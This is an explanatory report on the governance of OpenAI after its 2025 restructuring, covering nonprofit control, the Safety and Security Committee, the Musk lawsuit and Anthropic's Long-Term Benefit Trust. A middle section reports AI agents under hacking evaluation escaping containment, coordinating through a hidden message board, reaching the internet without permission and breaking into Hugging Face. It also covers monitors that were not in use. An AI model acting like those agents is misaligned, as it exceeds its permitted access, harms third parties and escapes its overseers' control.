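The need for ordinary shares was a reason to lift the cap on profits, but not to end the nonprofit's control. Investors may have wanted both, since four directors had nearly wiped out their investment a year earlier.

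Critics focused on the loss of control. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a rich but sidelined nonprofit would leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* told the attorneys general that they would lose their power to protect the public, which came from their authority over charities. The letter also asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress in 2023 as important had become obstacles a year later.

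On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. OpenAI had already dropped the part of its restructuring plan that critics most disliked when it sent that reply in mid-May.

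### The reversal

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the decision as the result of "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

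OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on profits. In a letter to staff, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of many AGI companies. This is a weak argument for removing the cap. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors never reach the cap. It limits their returns only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the case it was meant for. Altman made a better argument in the same letter, that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing and might eventually need trillions. A cap would make that money harder to raise, because investors could buy uncapped shares in OpenAI's rivals.

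Investors were willing to accept nonprofit control. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) cites Altman as saying that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, Altman said the compromise was good enough for investors that "they're happy to continue to fund us". So OpenAI could apparently raise the money without ending nonprofit control, as long as it offered ordinary shares.

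OpenAI's leaders may have had a reason of their own to keep it. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites this report and warns that if the nonprofit's directors are loyal mostly to the company, their powers will mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

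### Who owns the company

The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, when the deal closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Altman reportedly took no shares.

Since the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, its control depends on special shares and on agreements with California and Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract that San Francisco's Superior Court can enforce and that neither side can end alone. Delaware attached similar conditions to a statement that it would not object to the restructuring.

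### The power to choose directors

The Foundation holds special shares, called Class N stock, that give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. While the Foundation holds this stock, the company needs its written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares.

Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain, which found this provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, says it weakens the Foundation's control. The threat was small under the October 2025 ownership split. If the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have had to support it, so Microsoft could have blocked it by siding with the Foundation. The Foundation would also have chosen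 the replacement. But its 26% stake will shrink if the company issues more shares, which will make removals easier.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N stock. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its Class N rights. California cannot veto these changes, but it would have time to ask a court to intervene.

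This is still much less power than the nonprofit used to have. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the for-profit company and could order it to do almost anything. Now the company's own board runs the business, and if the Foundation dislikes a decision about advertising, for example, it has to persuade those directors or replace them.

### Safety decisions

OpenAI agreed to a stricter rule on safety and security than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. Its certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission on those issues, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

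Suppose a new model would earn $20 billion but might help someone make a pathogen. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $20 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may consider only whether releasing the model would help ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Commercial considerations can still affect that judgment, because the Charter says OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge to have any influence. A director could sincerely argue that delaying the release would hurt the mission by letting a more careless rival get ahead.

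The rule also applies only to safety and security. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other matters where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

Stockholders with 2% of the shares, worth $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation, could sue if the company's directors broke the rule. In a podcast interview recorded a week after the deal (80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*), Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, argued that such a suit is now more likely to succeed because the mission is in the company's certificate. But few investors with that much at stake will want to sue the company for releasing a profitable product too soon.

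The main check on releases is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated September 15, 2024, a year before the restructuring. The California memorandum quotes one phrase from the consent, which makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" behind OpenAI's models. The rest was still secret in November 2025, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish it.

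The committee's strongest power under the memorandum is to order safety measures or stop a release, even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract between the company and the Foundation that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority. Google's management, by contrast, can reorganise its safety committees without asking anyone.

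It is less clear whether the SSC can stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, but the memorandum mentions only release as something it can halt. The answer may depend on the unpublished consent and the contract. The question matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

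When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC. Under the California agreement, the committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

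Whoever chairs the SSC therefore has no duty to the company's stockholders. The other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, also served as company directors, so they did have that duty, but on safety decisions they had to set it aside and consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-meaning people can switch reliably between two roles. The group argues that if the directors end up loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them will mean very little, because they would be supervising themselves.

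OpenAI agreed to two remedies. Directors who serve on both boards would take annual training on their duties from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. And by October 28, 2026, a year after the restructuring, a second Foundation director would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI could meet this requirement by having an existing Foundation director leave the company's board. Six of the eight Foundation directors could still serve on both boards.

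The Foundation did get a practical way to check what the company tells it. The company must provide staff, research and access to its models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably asks for them, and the Foundation's board settles any dispute over what is reasonable. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 complained that they could not trust what he told them. Directors with similar doubts could now require the company to provide engineers to investigate.

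### The Charter and the annual reports

OpenAI also agreed to publish the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that this was "one of the key concessions that we got". The commitment means OpenAI can't quietly drop the Charter, including its promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI.

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI would have to put the Charter's stop-and-assist promise into its certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding, and OpenAI has not done so. 80,000 Hours nevertheless describes the Charter as still binding.

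The company must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year.

These terms changed how the states supervise OpenAI. The states' authority comes through the charity, so it shrank when the charity gave up managing the business. But they can now enforce specific promises and ask questions at regular meetings, and Not For Private Gain says they may supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before.

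### Swapping the cap for shares

Before the restructuring, investors' returns stopped at a negotiated cap, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above it. Now all stockholders, including the Foundation, gain in proportion to their shares.

The table compares what the nonprofit would get under a hypothetical $100 billion cap on all investors' combined returns with what it would get from a 26% stake. For simplicity, it leaves out the small ordinary stake that the nonprofit also held.

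| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The 26% stake pays more than a claim on all value above $100 billion only if the company is worth less than about $135 billion.

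OpenAI has never disclosed the total of the caps, and it may have been far higher than $100 billion. A 26% stake is better for the nonprofit than a right to profits above the caps whenever the company is worth less than about 1.35 times their total. If the caps totaled $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have done better with the shares until the company was worth about $1.35 trillion. With caps that high, it would have got nothing from its right to the profits above them at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

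The nonprofit therefore gave up part of a possible fortune in exchange for more money if OpenAI's success is less extreme. The chairman's main point in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) is that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, though it did not say how quickly. That money could do a great deal of good, and the nonprofit might have waited many years for it under the old terms. But if OpenAI ever earns a large share of the world's income, the public will get much less of it than it would have before the restructuring.

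People disagree about whether 26% was a fair price. According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half the shares, because the claim it was selling could be worth trillions if AGI goes well. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and Bonta's agreement not to object relied on the terms being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain says that outsiders can't judge the price without knowing the old caps and the terms of the Foundation's warrant.

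The warrant gives the Foundation the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040. The Foundation would get more shares the further the price is above the target, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Depending on that number, the warrant could restore much or very little of what the nonprofit lost in the extreme cases.

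Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. But OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a rushed release that ruined the company in 2030 would make the warrant worthless. The Foundation's ordinary shares are a more immediate problem. If the SSC halted a release and the company lost a tenth of its $500 billion value, the Foundation's stake would fall by $13 billion. The committee must ignore stockholders' finances, but its members also help run the Foundation, which depends on those shares.

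### AGI becomes a commercial product

In 2023 Altman told Congress that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's licence did not cover them, so OpenAI could have decided not to sell AGI at all if that seemed best for humanity.

The October 2025 deal ended that arrangement. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an independent expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. Previously, OpenAI's nonprofit board would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

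The nonprofit now has the same powers over AGI as over any other OpenAI product: it can choose the company's directors and halt a release on safety grounds. It has no separate right to decide who benefits from AGI. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", though it concedes nonprofit control of AGI would be hard to combine with a stock-market listing. Altman said on the day of the restructuring that a listing was the company's most likely path.

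### Was it a good deal?

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit kept control and became one of the richest charities in the world, and that the company can now raise the money it needs. Jennings, who under Delaware law represents the charity's beneficiaries (all of humanity), said the commitments put safety first and let OpenAI keep innovating. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company.

Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the restructuring was harder to call a great deal compared with the old structure, and easy to call a bad one compared with "what OpenAI should have been".

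Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the deal outright. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged the states to reject an earlier proposal for a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. When the restructuring closed, Public Citizen's co-president Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

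Weissman overlooks Altman's dismissal, which was an attempt to do just that. The attempt failed, and the restructuring did not remove the reasons it failed. OpenAI's staff can still threaten to leave, and the company still needs huge sums from outsiders. The states mainly added legal protection for directors who want to put safety first, and a way to intervene if directors don't.

The states protected the nonprofit's say over safety much better than its claim on profits. That may have been the right priority for people worried about catastrophe. It also cost investors less, though that could change if the SSC blocks a product they want to sell.

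### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to stop the restructuring in court. He had sued in 2024, claiming that his donations created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use them for the purpose he intended. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case continued, but offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed. She also saw signs that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

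The restructuring was complete by the time the trial opened in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk asked the court to undo it and to redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final decision.

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal reported that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

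The result of Musk's lawsuit removed a threat to OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing. It did not vindicate the restructuring, because neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it.

The next day Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that he would struggle on appeal, because the timing of his suit was a question of fact and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Swift (2026) reported a week later, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal.

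Musk is also pursuing antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. In July he won an order that could let the California court consider them, though Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, noted that the judge was sceptical of them. Two of his companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, which a jury will hear in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. That case is about competition between chatbots and will not settle what OpenAI owed its charity.

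As of early December 2026, there was no known Ninth Circuit ruling on the charity claims. If Musk wins the appeal, the judges will probably send the case back to the court in Oakland, which would finally have to decide whether the trust existed.

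## Has OpenAI's nonprofit used its power over safety?

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its power over model releases at least twice, according to testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, at the *Musk v. Altman* trial on May 12, 2026. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions, and that many other times its questions and requests for data had delayed a model before the final review. Not For Private Gain, which found the testimony in the trial transcript, reports that Kolter said nobody at the company pushed back.

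Kolter's sworn testimony is the best direct evidence that the committee acts, but it leaves out which models he meant, what worried the committee and how long the delays lasted. The requests may predate the October 2025 restructuring, since the committee became a board oversight committee in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its remit is broad. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here", so the delays could have been about weapons or a chatbot's effects on people's mental health.

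The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for small things. A two-week delay to a model that no customer is waiting for is a small concession. Kolter also described requests, although the committee can give orders. No public record shows it blocking a release that management was determined to make.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

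The hardest test so far of the nonprofit's power over safety involved unreleased models. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The models were running as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, and were looking for the answers to the hacking test. About 700 agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

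OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", in OpenAI's words as quoted by Not For Private Gain. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations within days. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were talking to each other.

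Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts went off on July 19 and that its investigators connected the agents to the attack the next day. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI found out only after the attack was over.

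OpenAI already had monitors that would probably have caught the agents. They read the reasoning that models write down as they work, and OpenAI used them on most of its internal coding agents but not on these evaluations. It later found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had both the warnings and the monitors, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected them. A safety committee could usefully have asked which dangerous tests were running without monitors and who had approved restarting them.

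### What did the committee know?

OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the SSC about the warning signs before the attack. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI's long account of the incident, published on August 26, does not mention the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly by September 11, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site.

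The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was not much use here. OpenAI meant the model behind most of the attack only for internal research, so it would not have come up for a final review. OpenAI also promised the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and restarting the evaluations in July seems to be such an action. But the contract containing this right is still secret. If OpenAI did not have to ask the committee before restarting the evaluations, the right is much narrower than it sounds.

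OpenAI did slow down afterwards. It locked away the main model's weights, held back its largest planned training run until August 28 and, according to Fortune (2026), paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI said this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It also required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

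These changes directly address what went wrong in early July, and they slowed OpenAI down in a close race. But as OpenAI described them, managers and engineers make the decisions, and the committee has no stated role.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems that summer. Not For Private Gain attributes those incidents to a contractor's mistakes in setting up the tests. The group considers OpenAI's incident the most serious because its agents defeated OpenAI's own containment and worked together on a large scale.

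### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model that reaches a "high" level of capability in one of these areas needs extra safeguards before release. At the "critical" level, OpenAI must stop developing the model until it has suitable safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

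OpenAI used the critical level in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its next flagship model, Astra, and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Much of the work on Astra was still paused on August 18, but OpenAI released the model in early September.

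Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for the pause but objects to how it chose the safeguards. The framework contained no standards for critical models because OpenAI had promised to write them before any model reached that level. OpenAI still hadn't written them when Astra did, so it worked them out as it went. Outsiders therefore had no standards set in advance for judging whether Astra was ready. The framework was last updated in April 2025, so it also did not mention the SSC's right under the restructuring agreements to halt a release.

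In late September OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer version of Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is the clearest case of OpenAI holding back a product because of how the model behaved. The SSC may have made the decision, since InternetUA reports that it has the final say on releases such as Astra, but management could just as well have made it. If InternetUA is right, the committee also allowed the first Astra's release about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

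In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also accused OpenAI of ignoring the framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the model's high hacking ability called for. OpenAI disputed this, Fortune (2026) reported. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which does the work under the framework, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

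### A second, narrower framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker in four places.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No such promise |
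| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging thresholds and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group is responsible | Not assigned to that group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

California can fine OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, the weaker of the two documents, while the stronger one remains largely voluntary. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI is less committed to the promises it left out of the framework. But OpenAI's lawyers may have been responding to the law, since any developer would be tempted to promise less when it can be fined for breaking a promise.

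The last row of the table looks especially unfortunate after July, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which does cover research and internal use, and has sections on containing models in isolated environments and monitoring their behaviour.

### Part-time overseers

The SSC can act only on what its members know, and they are part-time directors. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company. In September, Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive.

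Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not deserve much weight. Still, it is an odd way to describe the nonprofit, which agreed with two states to oversee the company's safety decisions.

The Foundation can ask the company for staff and model access free of charge, so the committee could borrow some of those 200 people. But they would then return to working for the managers whose decisions they had been checking.

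In October 2026 three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face incident. All three denied leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

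The letter is their side of an employment dispute. But even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire all three, the committee has a problem if other employees conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous. On November 16, OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). That meets the request for outside auditors, at least for a first phase.

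### Paul Christiano joins the board

In July, OpenAI added two directors to both the Foundation and company boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The Foundation then had ten directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having business ties to OpenAI or its market, including Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.

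On September 9, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and the SSC, but not to the company's board. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback while working at OpenAI, left in 2021, and founded a research centre that studies whether AI systems might threaten their makers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and he asked people to judge the company by results they could check from outside.

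OpenAI had agreed with the states that by late October it would name a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement about seven weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners of the restructuring's first year, calls the appointment a last-minute bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing does suggest that, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have found someone far less likely to embarrass it. Christiano knows enough to question OpenAI's researchers about technical details, and his resignation would make headlines.

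He can't outvote the others, though. Nine of the eleven Foundation directors still sit on both boards. On the SSC, he and Kolter have no duty to the company's stockholders, but the other three members do, unless the committee's membership has changed since the restructuring.

### Promises kept, and promises nobody can check

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware in September. It rated five as kept, including the Foundation's control over the choice of directors and the SSC's ability to delay models. It rated three as potentially broken: the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most company directors be independent. OpenAI can reply on independence that Altman is the only director who works for the company, and that the agreement lets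 the board decide whether outside interests compromise a director's independence.

The group rated eight more commitments "presumed compliant", which mostly means it saw no sign of a breach and had no way to look for one. These commitments include the SSC's approval right and the regular meetings with the attorneys general.

OpenAI had promised an annual public report on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. None had been published when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and no published copy had been found by early December. The group had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had intervened, what staff the committee had and how the company had kept it informed about incidents.

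The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about its grants. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year as a start on its $25 billion commitment. Not For Private Gain puts that $1 billion at less than 1% of the Foundation's stake in the company, by then worth nearly $200 billion.

### California sues

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and putting growth ahead of safety. He also said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had told the public about only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua.

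Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and he is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. In his complaint, Bonta describes OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas as stonewalling.

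No court has ruled on Bonta's claims, but his suit gives OpenAI's voluntary statements more weight than before, because he argues that the company deceived the public by describing safeguards it did not always use. If he wins, ignoring a published safety policy could become expensive even where no AI law requires the company to follow it, though companies might respond by publishing less.

Bonta sued the Foundation too, treating it as jointly responsible for what it was supposed to oversee. A year earlier, he had agreed to a restructuring that relied on the nonprofit to keep the company safe.

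### The stock-market listing waits

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. On September 11, Altman told Fortune that concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked whether the listing would come in 2026 or 2027, he said "not 2026" (Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how companies and governments could work together.

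The delay makes staff and investors wait longer to sell their shares on the open market, but Altman would also have had commercial reasons to wait. California was investigating OpenAI, and the company would have had to explain the Hugging Face attack to new investors. It was also not short of money after raising $122 billion in March. Nothing public suggests that the Foundation asked for the delay.

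Once OpenAI goes public, thousands of outsiders will own part of a company whose directors they cannot choose. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and fellow campaigner Orson Aguilar urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain that risk before selling them shares. They point out that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board, because that power comes from its separate Class N stock. After such a sale, the Foundation would no longer lose billions by halting a release, but its directors would be imposing the entire loss on other people, who would probably fight them over it.

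## Who controls Anthropic?

Two small groups choose Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders has enough votes to elect the other three. Anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since November 19, 2026, but public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. The trust has been slow to use its power, and it lost its new board majority in May 2026 when a director it had elected resigned.

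### Why a public benefit corporation was not enough

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since its founding in 2021. When it announced the trust in 2023, it said the founders wanted more than PBC status because a PBC's directors, though allowed to consider the public's interests, still answer only to stockholders and are often paid in shares.

Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder" to choose directors with the public in mind. It did so because it expected AI to have unusually large externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal brings to people who took no part in it. A factory's customers and suppliers can bargain with it, for example, but its neighbours can't charge it for the smoke. The externalities Anthropic expected from AI ranged from better health to "fundamental threats to humanity".

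Anthropic thought profit and public benefit usually went together in ordinary business, so it did not want the trust to interfere there. The trustees would concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because releasing a model a month before a rival can seem like an ordinary commercial decision if no one yet knows the model is dangerous.

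The founders planned for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, but it was not due to elect a director until 2023. Lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses in the design and turn the committee into a trust.

### How the trust works

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now elect their own successors. According to Morley and colleagues, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

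A special class of shares, Class T, lets the trust elect and remove directors. In 2023 Anthropic's board had five seats. The trust would at first be able to fill one, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, and would get a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Anthropic wanted to phase the power in so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure, and because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult. Anthropic also created a board seat for its newer investors.

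The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. This right is useful, but the trustees have to know enough to decide what to ask for.

### Seventeen months without a majority

The trust gained the right to elect directors faster than it used it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post about the company's charter, reported that the trust would be able to elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November. By that November it had appointed one, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. It appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

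On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The board had grown to seven by then, so a majority required four.

Anthropic had promised the trust a board majority by 2027 and met that deadline, but the trustees could have had the majority about seventeen months earlier. They may have seen no need to hurry because they trusted the founders, or struggled to find suitable people. Neither the trust nor the company is known to have explained the delay.

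It is unclear which four directors Anthropic was counting. Besides Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, the board included Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic had announced Liddell's appointment in February without saying who made it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) concluded by elimination that the trust must have appointed him. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first thought so too, then decided that Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei instead.

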